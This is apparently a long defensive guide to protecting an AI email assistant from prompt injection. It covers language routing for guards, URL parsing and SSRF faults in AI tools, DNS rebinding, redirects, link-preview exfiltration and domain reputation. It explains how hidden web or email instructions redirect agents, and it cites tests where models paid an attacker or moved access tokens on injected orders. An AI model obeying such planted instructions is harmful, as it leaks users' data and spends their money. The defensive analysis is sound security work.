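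A translation model can also follow an injected instruction. If the email contains an instruction to translate a paragraph as "Thank you for your order", the guard may receive only that harmless sentence while the assistant reads the original. The translator should therefore have no tools, and the guard should check both versions. The assistant could read only the English translation that the guard has checked, but then a mistranslated amount or date would reach the summary. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating before the guard runs but did not test this. In their data, some guards changed more verdicts when the translated request was in a different language from the agent's English notes, which is a reason to translate either everything the guard reads or none of it.

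A system can restrict an assistant's tools even when its guard can't understand the text. For example, the assistant can summarise an Amharic email but can't open its links, send messages or change records while the email is in its context. In Costa and colleagues' tests, policies on tool calls stopped every counted injection but also blocked many legitimate tasks. Applying the policies only to untested languages would limit this disruption to a small part of the mail, but the policies would not stop a false summary.

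The last option is to ask a person. An office manager who can't read Amharic can't judge the email, but she can judge the proposed action if the software shows her the recipient, the file and the amount. The software should take these details from the tool call, not from the assistant's description of it. Someone who reads the language can judge the email too, but may be hard to find. Nobody on Demirkiran and Ernstberger's team read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those requests with back-translation and two language models. Asking too often teaches people to approve without reading, so the software should ask only about consequential actions.

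### When the languages do not match

A German paragraph inside an English invoice might be an attempt to get past an English-only filter. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that such mismatches occur in real attacks. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with one page that contains an injection and one that doesn't, and most of the injections come from live websites. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page. The most common mismatch is an English injection on a page in another language, probably because attackers copy the same text onto many sites or expect models to follow English well.

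The share may not be typical of all web pages. Chen and colleagues started with pages that an existing classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged, so the collection will overrepresent English attacks if those tools detect them best. Also, about a sixth of the pairs come from an older benchmark with synthetic attacks.

Even if the figure held for email, a mismatch rule would miss about three-quarters of the injections. The rule would help least in an office whose mail is mostly in English, since an English injection would match the rest of the message. A Polish company would gain more from checking for unexpected English, but the check would also flag a lot of harmless English.

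Mismatches have many ordinary causes:

- Companies in Canada, Belgium and Switzerland often add legal notices in two or more languages.
- A reply may quote an earlier message in another language.
- A customer may switch languages within a sentence, as many multilingual people do.
- Product descriptions and error messages are often in English whatever the language of the email.
- The language identifier may simply have given a short segment the wrong label.

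In the earlier calculation, 100 of the 100,000 emails were malicious. If 5% of the harmless emails and 24 of the malicious ones contain a passage in another language, the rule raises 5,019 alarms, of which about 0.5% are correct. A mismatch alone is therefore a poor reason to block an email, and is more useful for deciding which guard should read the passage. Software can narrow the rule by ignoring known footers and quoted messages, and by comparing the passage with the sender's earlier mail. A foreign-language passage in almost invisible type deserves more suspicion than one in a normal legal notice.

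The assistant's output can also be in an unexpected language. If the office manager asks in English for a summary and receives Spanish, the model may have followed an instruction in the email. An attacker could ask for Spanish to avoid an output filter that works well only in English. But the model may also have switched to the language of the invoice, or she may have asked for a draft to a customer in Madrid. The software should take the expected language from her settings or request, not from anything the model wrote after reading the email. If the output is in a different language without a clear reason, the software can send the answer to a guard tested in Spanish and display it without active links or external images.

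No published experiment appears to test language identification itself as a defence against injection. To test it, researchers would have to run the same attacks with and without language-based routing, count the successful attacks and the legitimate tasks lost, and then let attackers switch languages. Until someone does this, the case for routing rests on differences between guards, which are well documented for harmful requests but much less so for injections.

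### The fairness objection

Blocking a language because of a weakness in the company's software denies service to everyone who writes in it. Automated safety systems often already serve these people badly. Sabadin and colleagues argue that such systems flag too much of their ordinary speech and miss more of the harm directed at them, because the systems classify messages by their form instead of by what they do. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of 55 combinations the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so a newer system may not help people who write in those.

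A guard can also learn to treat a language as a sign of danger. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only the harmful half of their training data. The guard then gave higher risk scores to any text in a non-Latin script, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating matching harmless examples as well corrected the error, but a rule that blocks Chinese would make the same error by design.

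Routing resolves much, but not all, of the objection. People can still write in their own language and get a response, but if every invoice from a Somali supplier has to wait for approval while German ones go straight through, the Somali supplier gets paid later. A company can reduce this difference by measuring delays in each language and testing guards first in the languages with the most waiting.

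An evaluation of a guard should report missed attacks as well as false alarms. A guard that flags nothing in Somali has a false-positive rate of zero but catches no attacks. Sabadin and colleagues warn that a system can therefore look fairest in the language it processes worst.

### A routing table for a guard tested in eight languages

Suppose a service has tested its guard in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch and Polish. Bansal and Mishra also list eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3, but even with a developer's list, a service needs to test the guard on the kind of text it receives. The sample has to be large enough to estimate recall precisely. If the guard catches 45 of 50 Polish injections, its true recall could be from about 79% to 96%. If it catches 450 of 500, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%.

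The service also has a second guard, which it has tested on injections in Thai and Indonesian, and a translation system that works well for Turkish. It could use these rules:

| Result for a segment | Check | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight languages, with a score above the threshold | Main guard | Use its normal tools, subject to all other checks |
| Thai or Indonesian | Second guard | The same, if recall and false positives meet the same standard |
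| Turkish | Main guard on the original and the translation; a flag on either counts | Summarise; open links or send messages only after approval |
| A language with no tested guard or reliable translation, such as Wolof | Main guard, but a "safe" verdict gives no extra permission | Summarise with a warning to the user; no links or outgoing messages |
| Undetermined, very short | Main guard on the segment together with its neighbours | Follow the rule for the neighbours if they have a clear label |
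| Undetermined, longer | Main guard and, if available, a large multilingual model | Summarise; open links or send messages only after approval |

The strictest rule for any segment applies to the whole email, because the assistant reads all the segments together. The English invoice with the German sentence keeps its normal permissions after the guard has checked each part, because both languages are on the tested list. If the sentence were in Wolof, the assistant would lose access to links and outgoing messages. The software should also show the user which rule applied, so that they can find out why a supplier's payment is missing.

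Suppose the service receives 10,000 emails a month. Of these, 9,300 are in the eight languages, 250 in Thai or Indonesian, 200 in Turkish, 100 in languages without support, and 150 undetermined. If the service rejected everything outside the eight languages, it would lose 700 emails. Under the routing table, the 250 Thai and Indonesian emails get normal service, and the other 450 get at least a summary. If one in five of those 450 needs a further action, staff have to approve or carry out 90 actions a month.

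Wrong labels limit the protection. If 1% of the 9,300 emails are actually in another language, 93 emails a month get normal permissions after a check by a guard that nobody has tested in their language. An attacker can try to cause such errors, for example by mixing languages within a sentence. The assistant's normal permissions should therefore restrict where it can send data, even when an email is in English.

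The service needs a similar table for the language of its users' requests, because LinguaGuardBench found that results changed with that language even when the email stayed the same. The service should give Turkish-speaking users a guard whose error rates remain acceptable on Turkish requests, rather than give them fewer tools. The service should repeat the tests whenever it changes the guard, because a new version can improve in English and get worse in Turkish.

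## Reading a URL correctly and fetching it safely

To find the amount due, the assistant has to open the link in the supplier's email. Its software must work out which server the link leads to, then make sure the request goes only there. In 2026, security advisories described mistakes in one or both steps in at least nine AI tools.

### The parts of a URL

A URL can have seven parts:

`https://anna@billing.supplier.example:8443/invoices/october?id=4821#total`

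| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the protocol |
| User information | `anna` | Gives a login name, sometimes with a password |
| Host | `billing.supplier.example` | Names the server to contact |
| Port | `8443` | Selects a service on that server; HTTPS uses 443 by default |
| Path | `/invoices/october` | Names the page or file |
| Query | `id=4821` | Passes further values to the server |
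| Fragment | `total` | Marks a place on the page; the browser does not send it |

Only the host and port determine where the request goes. Whoever writes the link can put almost anything in the other parts, including the name of a company unrelated to the host.

### Why searching for a trusted name fails

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can fetch pages from certain trusted domains without asking the user. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could have put that name in front of their own domain, and Claude Code might then have sent requests to the attacker's server without the user's consent.

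The most general part of a host name is on the right. The owner of attacker.example can create any name that ends in .attacker.example, including one that starts with a supplier's full domain. The table shows four addresses that a poorly written test for supplier.example would wrongly accept.

| Address | Registrable domain | Careless test that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| `https://supplier.example.attacker.example/invoice` | attacker.example | The host starts with the trusted name |
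| `https://supplier.example@attacker.example/invoice` | attacker.example | The trusted name comes straight after `https://` |
| `https://attacker.example/supplier.example/invoice` | attacker.example | The address contains the trusted name |
| `https://pay-supplier.example/invoice` | pay-supplier.example | The host ends with the trusted name |

A correct test first extracts the host and then compares whole labels, the pieces between the dots. A host belongs to a trusted domain d if

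host = d, or host ends with "." + d.

The dot excludes pay-supplier.example but still allows billing.supplier.example.

The visible text of a link can also mislead. An HTML email can display "supplier.example/invoice" as the text of a link to attacker.example. If the visible text looks like an address, software can parse both it and the link's actual URL and compare their registrable domains. A mismatch is only weak evidence of an attack, because many newsletters send links through a service that counts clicks.

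### How the Public Suffix List gives the registrable domain

The last two labels of a host are the registrable domain for www.example.com, but for www.example.co.uk they are only co.uk. Each registry decides which endings people can register names under, so no formula works for all of them. Volunteers therefore maintain the Public Suffix List, which records these endings, such as com and co.uk.

Software finds the longest ending on the list that matches the host and adds the label to its left. For mail.example.co.uk, both uk and co.uk match, and co.uk is longer, so the registrable domain is example.co.uk. Mozilla explains that if the list has no entry for the last label, the default is to treat it like .com. This default produces the results in the table above for .example, which is reserved for documentation.

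The list also includes endings that companies run, such as github.io, where GitHub hosts its users' sites. Software that ignores these entries treats thousands of unrelated users' sites as one domain. Some firewalls use the list to reject `*.github.io` as an allowlist entry, because it would admit all those sites, but they accept `*.github.com`.

The list usually changes a few times a week, so a copy bundled with a program soon goes out of date. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browsers follow, warns that the list can't provide a hard security boundary because different programs have different copies. The registrable domain is useful for grouping addresses and looking up a domain's history, but a list of exact hosts is safer for deciding what a program may fetch.

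### When two parsers find different hosts

Programs that parse URLs follow one of two main standards. RFC 3986, from 2005, defines a general syntax, while WHATWG's standard describes what browsers do, even with malformed addresses. Browsers treat a backslash in a web address as a forward slash. RFC 3986 does not permit backslashes, and programs based on it handle them in different ways. Two parsers may therefore find different hosts in the same address.

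vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, had this problem. It can load images, audio and video from addresses that users supply, and its operator can restrict the permitted hosts. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, vLLM used one Python library to check the host and another to make the request. With a suitably placed backslash, the first library found a permitted host while the second connected to another one.

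The first fix was incomplete. One of vLLM's two loading functions made its requests with a third library, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) shows that this library also parsed URLs differently from the checker. The checker treated everything after the backslash as part of the path, while the library treated the text before an @ sign as user information and read the host from what followed. Version 0.17.0 fixed this second fault.

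The checker and the fetcher must therefore use the same parsed result. The software should parse the URL once, check its parts and build the request from them. If the fetching library accepts only a string, the software can assemble a new URL from the checked parts and discard the original.

It can also refuse addresses that contain backslashes or user information, since ordinary web links rarely need either. The WHATWG standard treats both as validation errors, but its parser records such errors and continues parsing. Refusing every address with a validation error would be too strict, because a stray space around a copied address also counts as one.

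Parsing also converts IP addresses written in unusual ways to their standard form. Under WHATWG's rules, the host `0xffffffff` becomes 255.255.255.255 and `1.2.3` becomes 1.2.0.3. A filter that searches the original text for forbidden addresses would miss these forms.

### Punycode and look-alike hosts

DNS host names conventionally use only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. Punycode encodes other characters using this set, and each encoded label begins with `xn--`. In WHATWG's examples, faß.example becomes `xn--fa-hia.example` and ☕.example becomes `xn--53h.example`. Software should use the encoded form in allowlists and logs because DNS uses it.

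An attacker could register the supplier's name with a Cyrillic ѕ as the first letter. The name would look like supplier.example, but its Punycode form is `xn--upplier-iog.example`. An exact allowlist would reject it without a special test. The danger is greater when the assistant may open any public site, or when the office manager has to approve a link by looking at its host. The approval window could show the Punycode form whenever a host resembles a known one.

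The Unicode Consortium's skeleton method, which finds look-alike words in text, can find these hosts too. Software decodes the Punycode and flags a host if its skeleton matches that of a different host that matters to the company. This catches the Cyrillic ѕ, a name made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, and examp1e.com with the digit one. The software should compute the skeleton from the parsed host, since parsing already normalises characters in a way similar to NFKC. The order of these steps can matter because the look-alike table and NFKC replace 31 characters differently, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

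A domain's ending can also help separate legitimate names from suspicious ones. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "circle" written in Cyrillic letters is reasonable under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain, but suspicious under .com. This rule has exceptions, because a legitimate domain can combine a name in one script with an ending in another.

Skeletons do not catch misspellings or added words, as in supplier-payments.example. Software can count how many letters differ between two names, but unrelated short names often differ by only one or two. A record of the hosts the supplier has linked to before is more helpful.

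### Server-side request forgery

An assistant usually opens links from a server, which may be able to reach machines that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination they choose. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, describes a service that fetches images from addresses its users supply. If the service doesn't check the address, someone can supply the address of an internal administration page, or use the `file` scheme to request a file from the server's disk.

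With an AI assistant, the attacker may not need to use the service himself. The hidden sentence on the invoice page could tell the model to open an internal address, which would put the reply in the model's context along with the inbox data. OWASP (2024), a non-profit organisation for software security, points out that services that accept connections only from their own machine often require no login. Many cloud servers can also fetch their settings, and sometimes temporary credentials, from a metadata address that is not reachable from the internet.

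Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, had a fault that could expose such credentials. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) reports that the library could download files from malicious URLs in a conversation's message history. The fault affected only applications that accepted this history from outside users.

A forged request can do harm even if the attacker never sees the reply. MDN notes that the response time or status code may reveal which internal services exist. In the vLLM case, according to NVD, an attacker could make the whole system unstable by sending false performance figures to an internal management service.

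### A safe order for fetching a page

Software can prevent most of these faults by fetching each page in this order:

1. Parse the address once. Accept only HTTPS, or HTTP if the task really needs it. Refuse user information and unexpected ports.
2. Check the host against the company's allowlist or blocklist.
3. Look up all the host's IP addresses. If the lookup fails, stop.
4. Refuse the request if any of the addresses is private, link-local or otherwise reserved.
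5. Connect to one of the checked addresses without looking up the name again, and verify the HTTPS certificate against the host name.
6. If the server replies with a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new address.
7. Stop at a set number of redirects, amount of data or length of time, and refuse unexpected types of content.

Step 3 is necessary because a harmless-looking name can point to an internal address. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026), the web tools in PraisonAI, a toolkit for agents, checked only hosts written as IP addresses and never looked up names, so an attacker needed just a domain with an ordinary DNS record for an internal address.

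If the lookup fails, the software must refuse the request. CodeWhale, a coding agent, used to let the request proceed, on the assumption that it would fail too. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* explains that an attacker's DNS server could first report that the name did not exist, then answer the second lookup with 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. The fixed version blocks the request whenever the lookup fails.

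For step 4, dipsylala's *CWE 918*, a checklist for programmers, gives the main IPv4 ranges to refuse:

- Private networks: `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16`
- The computer itself: `127.0.0.0/8`
- Link-local addresses, which include the usual cloud metadata address: `169.254.0.0/16`

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed, so `10.0.0.0/8` covers every address that starts with 10. IPv6, the newer address system, has its own private and link-local ranges and several ways to embed an IPv4 address. Pydantic AI's repair missed some of these embedded forms. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) reports that the metadata address could get past the blocklist in an IPv6 form, but only where a developer had allowed local addresses for that download. Software should extract any embedded IPv4 address before it tests the ranges.

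The limits in step 7 depend on the task. For the invoice, the company might allow five redirects, 10 seconds and 5 MB. The time limit should cover the whole download, because a hostile server can keep a connection open by sending one byte at a time. The size limit should apply to the data after decompression, because a small compressed file can expand into a very large one. The software could accept HTML, plain text and PDF. It should check the first bytes of the file as well as the type the server declares, because the server may declare the wrong type.

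The company should also put the fetching software on a network with no route to internal systems, so a mistake in one of the steps does not immediately expose those systems.

### DNS rebinding

Step 5 prevents DNS rebinding, in which a name changes its address between the check and the connection. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker gives the assistant a link to a domain whose DNS server he controls.
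2. The checking software looks up the name, receives a public address and approves it.
3. The fetching software looks up the name again. This time, the attacker's server answers with an internal address.
4. The fetching software connects to the internal machine.

Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, had this fault. It looked up the host once and rejected internal addresses, then let its web client look up the host again, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3647* (2026). The same fault appears in WeKnora's web-fetching tool, described in GCVE's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026), and in FastGPT, a platform for building agents. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42344* lists no public patch for FastGPT at publication. OpenClaw, an AI agent, had a rebinding fault in its browser tool, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026).

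These advisories show that the faults existed, but not that criminals used them. Rebinding also requires the attacker to run a DNS server and get the timing right. The OSV entry for Open WebUI lists the attack as complex and the overall severity as medium.

HTTPS provides some extra protection. An internal machine is unlikely to have a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, so the connection would probably fail before the fetching software sent its request. This protection is lost if the software accepts plain HTTP or ignores certificate errors.

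Fetching a URL safely is harder when a pipeline loads pages in a real browser, for example to find hidden text. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87996* describes another Open WebUI fault, in which Python code checked the address but the browser then looked up the name itself. Playwright, the tool that controlled the browser, could not make the browser use the checked address. A company can instead send all the browser's traffic through a proxy, a server that looks up each name, checks the address and makes the connection. The proxy also checks the addresses of images and scripts that the page loads from other hosts.

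### Redirects and shortened links

A redirect is a reply that tells the client to request another address. URL shorteners use redirects to send visitors from a short link to the original long one. An open redirect is a page on an ordinary site that forwards visitors to whatever address the URL's query string contains. Site owners often build such pages to count clicks on outgoing links, but an attacker can use them to make a link start with a respected domain.

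The table traces a shortened link in an email that appears to come from the supplier. The company allows the assistant to open any public HTTPS site.

| Request | Server's reply | Software that checks only the first address | Software that checks every address |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://short.example/q7` | Redirect to the next row | Allows it | Allows it |
| `https://news.example/out?to=...` | Redirect to the address in the query | Follows it unchecked | Allows it |
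| `https://attacker.example/invoice` | Redirect to the next row | Follows it unchecked | Allows it |
| `http://192.168.0.10/` | An internal page | Fetches the page | Refuses HTTP and the private address |

If the company allowed only short.example and news.example, checking each address would stop the chain one step earlier, at attacker.example. Checking only the first address would make that allowlist almost useless, since a shortener can lead anywhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives such redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough. Another is that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

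PraisonAI's page-crawling tool, which is separate from the web tools above, had this fault. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* reports that the tool checked the first host, then used a web client that followed redirects automatically. Many web clients do this by default, so a developer has to turn this off and handle each redirect in code. Pages can also redirect through HTML or a script. A simple downloader ignores these redirects, but a browser follows them, which is another reason to check a browser's traffic at a proxy.

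The owner of a short link may be able to change its destination after the software has checked it, so the software should give the model the copy it fetched and checked. The summary should show the final host, not the shortener's. If the office manager later clicks the original link, she may still reach a different page.

Redirects are too common in legitimate email to count as evidence of an attack by themselves. A check should assess whether the final host is acceptable, based partly on any record of abuse.

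### Requests that happen before anyone clicks

Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch a link when someone posts it, to show the page's title and a picture. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains how this can leak data. A hostile instruction can make a chatbot post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. The chat program then fetches the link to build the preview, which sends the data to the attacker even if nobody clicks.

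This request comes from the chat company's servers, so the safe fetching procedure on the assistant's own server does not apply to it. The application has to prevent the preview when it posts the message. The security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out that Slack lets applications turn off link and media previews with two settings.

If the assistant's software fetches every link in incoming email to preview its title, a stranger can make the company's server send a request just by emailing the office manager. These fetches need the same checks as any other.

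Even on a safe, public host, some links confirm a subscription, approve a request or use up a one-time login as soon as any program opens them. The software should therefore fetch a link only when the task requires the page. To summarise the supplier's email, the assistant needs the invoice but not the unsubscribe link below it.

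## Domain reputation and blocklists

Parsing the supplier's link identifies the server the software would contact, but not whether criminals run it. Domain reputation is a judgement about a domain based on its recorded history, age and known abuse. If people reported the host for phishing last week, the software can refuse to open the page, so the model never reads it. Checking reputation is useful against known fraud but much weaker against hidden instructions, which often appear on sites with a clean record.

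### Where reputation data comes from

Companies that publish or sell reputation data combine several sources.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users and companies | Phishing and malware pages that people have encountered | Attacks that nobody has noticed yet |
| Crawlers | What a page contains and does when a program visits it | Pages whose servers show crawlers harmless content |
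| Passive DNS | Which names led to which IP addresses, and when | Names that nobody looked up through the participating DNS servers |
| Registration data | When someone registered a domain, and through which company | The owner, whose name is usually hidden |
| Certificate logs | Host names on new HTTPS certificates | Single sites under a wildcard certificate, which covers every name one level below a domain |
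| Hosting history | Which other sites use the same server | Which customer is responsible, if thousands share the server |

Attackers reuse servers and page templates, so one reported page can lead to many others. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from a single phishing URL and generates rules to find the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 URLs that were missing from the researchers' original data, about 750 per campaign.

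Hacked sites are harder to judge because the domain may be ten years old, with a clean record until the break-in. Blocking the whole domain would also block the owner's legitimate pages, so a list needs entries for single URLs as well as for domains.

### A Safe Browsing lookup

Google Safe Browsing is the list service behind the phishing warnings in Chrome and several other browsers. Programs using it traditionally downloaded threat lists periodically and allowed any URL not on them. According to Google's *Overview*, these downloaded lists have become less effective because threats now appear faster and in larger numbers. In version 5, a program can instead check every URL with Google's server, except those on sites in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of likely-benign sites.

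Suppose the invoice is at `https://billing.supplier.example/invoices/october?id=4821`. The software puts the URL into a standard form and drops the scheme. It then combines each of two hosts with each of four paths:

- Hosts: `billing.supplier.example` and `supplier.example`
- Paths: `/invoices/october?id=4821`, `/invoices/october`, `/invoices/` and `/`

The eight combinations, called expressions, let one list entry cover a single page, a folder or a whole domain. Google's *Real Time Mode* then specifies these steps:

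1. Compute a SHA256 hash, a 32-byte fingerprint, of each expression.
2. If any of the hashes is in the Global Cache, stop and check the downloaded threat lists instead.
3. Otherwise, take the first 4 bytes of each hash. If an earlier answer for one of these prefixes is still valid, use it.
4. Send the remaining prefixes to Google, which returns the full hashes of all listed threats that begin with them.
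5. Compare the full hashes. If one matches, the URL is unsafe. If none does, the result is "safe".

The last comparison prevents false alarms. A four-byte prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the list held 5 million entries, roughly one harmless URL in a hundred would share a prefix with a listed threat by chance. The full hashes of two different URLs practically never match.

A result of "safe" means only that Google has not listed the URL. If the connection fails, the result is "unsure", and the software should fall back on its downloaded lists. Software that cannot store these lists can use Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode*, which queries the server for every URL.

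The Global Cache may leave a gap for sites that host other people's content. If it contained the front page of a document service, every file on that service would match the cache. A malicious file uploaded an hour ago would then get only the older kind of check. Google could avoid this by leaving such services out of the cache.

### What the service learns about the user

Google receives the prefixes and the IP address of the computer that sends them. An assistant's requests normally come from the company's server, so the address identifies the company, not the office manager. An optional relay, run by another company, hides the IP address from Google. Version 5 also no longer requires the program to report which lists it has stored or which types of threat it is checking for.

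Google can't work out a URL from one 4-byte prefix, because a huge number of possible URLs share it, but it could confirm a guess. If it suspected that the assistant had opened the October invoice, it could compute that page's eight prefixes and search for a request that contained all of them. The protocol allows the software to add random prefixes, up to a total of 30, but the request would still contain the eight real ones. Sending each prefix separately through the relay would give better protection, because it would make the requests harder for Google to link.

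Safe Browsing also has a simpler method that sends the complete URL to Google. This is a bad choice for private links, such as the many invoice links that anyone with the full address can open. Safe Browsing is free only for non-commercial use, so a business would need Google's paid equivalent, Web Risk, or another supplier.

### How much the lists catch, and how late

*PhishLang* (2024) presents a phishing detector and checks whether two browser protection tools, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft SmartScreen, and two public blocklists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, also caught the pages it found. All four initially covered few of them. After the researchers reported the missing URLs, Safe Browsing's detection rate rose from 35% to 73% for pages that use JavaScript to evade scanners, and SmartScreen's rose from 18% to 86% for another evasive type. These tools could evidently recognise most of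 the pages once someone reported them, so a company that finds a phishing link should report it.

The URLs that PhishLumos found give a rough idea of how much many lists can catch together. The researchers submitted them to VirusTotal, which combines the results of 90 security engines. At least one engine eventually flagged 80.5% of the URLs, and none flagged the other 15,070. Some of these may have been harmless. But a single list would catch less than 90 engines combined, so a pipeline that relies on one will probably miss more than a fifth of such pages.

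A second blocklist helps only if it contains entries the first one lacks. Two lists that each catch 60% of phishing pages will together catch 84% if their detections are independent, but only 60% if one list copies the other.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measures delays between blocklists. Domains on the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, had a median detection time of 42 days and a mean of 277. Phishing.Database, a public list, added domains a median of 64 days after APWG, and Phishunt.io a median of 931 days after. The comparison starts from domains APWG had already detected, which favours APWG. Some of the long delays may also come from domains that attackers reused much later. Even so, the delays are far too long for a list meant to protect people from a current campaign.

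Delays in updating blocklists matter more for an assistant than for a person, because an assistant that summarises mail on arrival opens the link within seconds. The office manager might not open the invoice email until the next morning, when there has been a night to add new domains to the lists. The software should therefore repeat the lookup when she clicks the link, rather than reuse a "safe" result from the day before.

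### Blocking new domains

Domain age can help detect attacks too recent to appear on any blocklist. Many phishing domains are only days old, whereas most links in business email lead to domains that have existed for years. Registries publish registration dates through a protocol called RDAP, although some country registries omit them.

The table shows invented but plausible results for an assistant that opens 100,000 links, 100 of them malicious.

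| Block domains younger than | Malicious links blocked | Harmless links blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 7 days | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 30 days | 40 | 500 | 7% |
| 90 days | 55 | 1,500 | 4% |

Raising the limit from 7 to 30 days blocks 15 more malicious links and 400 more harmless ones, or about 27 harmless links for each malicious one. Raising it again to 90 days blocks about 67 more harmless links for each additional malicious one. The harmless links would mostly belong to new businesses, conference sites and product launches. As with emails from new senders, a milder response makes a longer limit practical. The assistant could summarise the email without opening the page and tell the office manager why.

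An attacker can get around the 30-day rule by registering a domain two months before the attack. More than half of the domains on APWG's list were over 30 days old when APWG detected them, and the median was 42 days. Some may have been in use much earlier, when they were still young enough for the rule to apply.

The registration date is also misleading on shared hosting. A site created an hour ago under github.io has the registration date of github.io itself. Passive DNS can show when a particular host name first appeared, but only after somebody has looked it up.

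### Scoring the text of a URL

A lexical classifier judges a URL by its characters, without visiting the page or consulting a list. It uses features such as the URL's length, digits, hyphens, words like "login", and company names in domains those companies don't own. *ClaimMirage* (2026) distinguishes typosquatting, which misspells a brand's name, from combosquatting, which adds other words to it. For example, supplier-payments.example is combosquatting if the supplier does not own it.

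Logistic regression is a simple way to combine the features. Training gives each one a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the features that are present:

s = starting value + the sum of (weight × feature value)

probability of phishing = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The table works through `https://supplier-payments.example/login/verify?account=4821` with invented weights.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
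|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −6.0 |
| Known company's name in another party's domain | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hyphens in the host | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "login" or "verify" in the path | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Longer than 50 characters | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

A total of −0.4 gives a probability of 40%. The real invoice link has only the length feature, so its total is −5.5 and its probability 0.4%. But the attacker controls the path in his own link, and shortening it to `/r` would lower the total from −0.4 to −3.1 and the probability to about 4% without changing the page.

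Published accuracy figures for such classifiers are often too high because researchers commonly split one collection of URLs at random into training and test data. If a campaign has hundreds of similar URLs, some land in each set, and the classifier is tested on near-copies of its training data. A more realistic test involves training on URLs collected up to a certain date and testing on later ones. Recall usually drops, because attackers have moved to new hosts and wording, and false positives can rise as legitimate sites adopt unfamiliar domain endings.

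The choice of harmless examples can also distort the results. If the harmless examples are mostly home pages and the phishing examples are full URLs with paths, the classifier may learn that any long path is dangerous and flag ordinary invoice links. Testing on links from the company's own mail would expose this.

Asking a language model to judge the URL introduces a different weakness. ClaimMirage finds that claims a domain name makes about itself can change a model's threat judgement. A logistic regression can also be fooled, but only through its input features, and an engineer can inspect every weight.

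### Injected pages on reputable sites

Reputation systems look for pages that steal passwords or install malware. A page with an instruction for language models may be harmless to human visitors, so the usual reports and scans are unlikely to flag it.

In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, site operators had placed 80.6% of the confirmed prompt injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied, such as job postings, and were spread over only 25 hosts. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions on 81 hosts. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, so popularity is some evidence, but not proof, that a domain is safe.

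These pages also last much longer than a typical phishing page. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. A blocklist of injected pages could therefore be useful even if it were updated slowly. It could list whole hosts where the operators added the injections themselves, but it would have to list individual pages on job boards.

The counts probably understate attacks on social media, because Common Crawl skips most sites that require a login. Google scanned the same archive and found few attempts at data theft, and those showed little sophistication. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

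GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, is a reputable domain, but it also hosts attacks on AI agents. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases, most of which were projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, but more than half of these targeted agents run by the project's maintainers. One was a seemingly ordinary fault report about Google's Gemini command-line tool, which contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place from which it could leak.

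A domain blocklist can't stop such an attack without blocking all of GitHub. A list of individual URLs could, but only after someone had found the comment, and an agent that sorts new reports reads them almost immediately. Removing the hidden comments worked better in this case. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the comments were removed.

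Domain reputation is more likely to work when attackers register their own domains. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site with a hidden instruction to buy a $3 licence. In Zscaler's test, which gave the agent a payment tool and no spending limit, four of 26 models made the payment. A filter could safely block the whole domain because the site had no legitimate visitors.

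Reputation checks can miss attacks that send money through a reputable domain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found hidden instructions that sent agents to payment pages on Stripe and PayPal. Both companies' domains have excellent reputations, and only the account the link leads to belongs to the attacker. Domain endings didn't help identify malicious pages either, since 73% of the pages in Unit 42's data were under .com.

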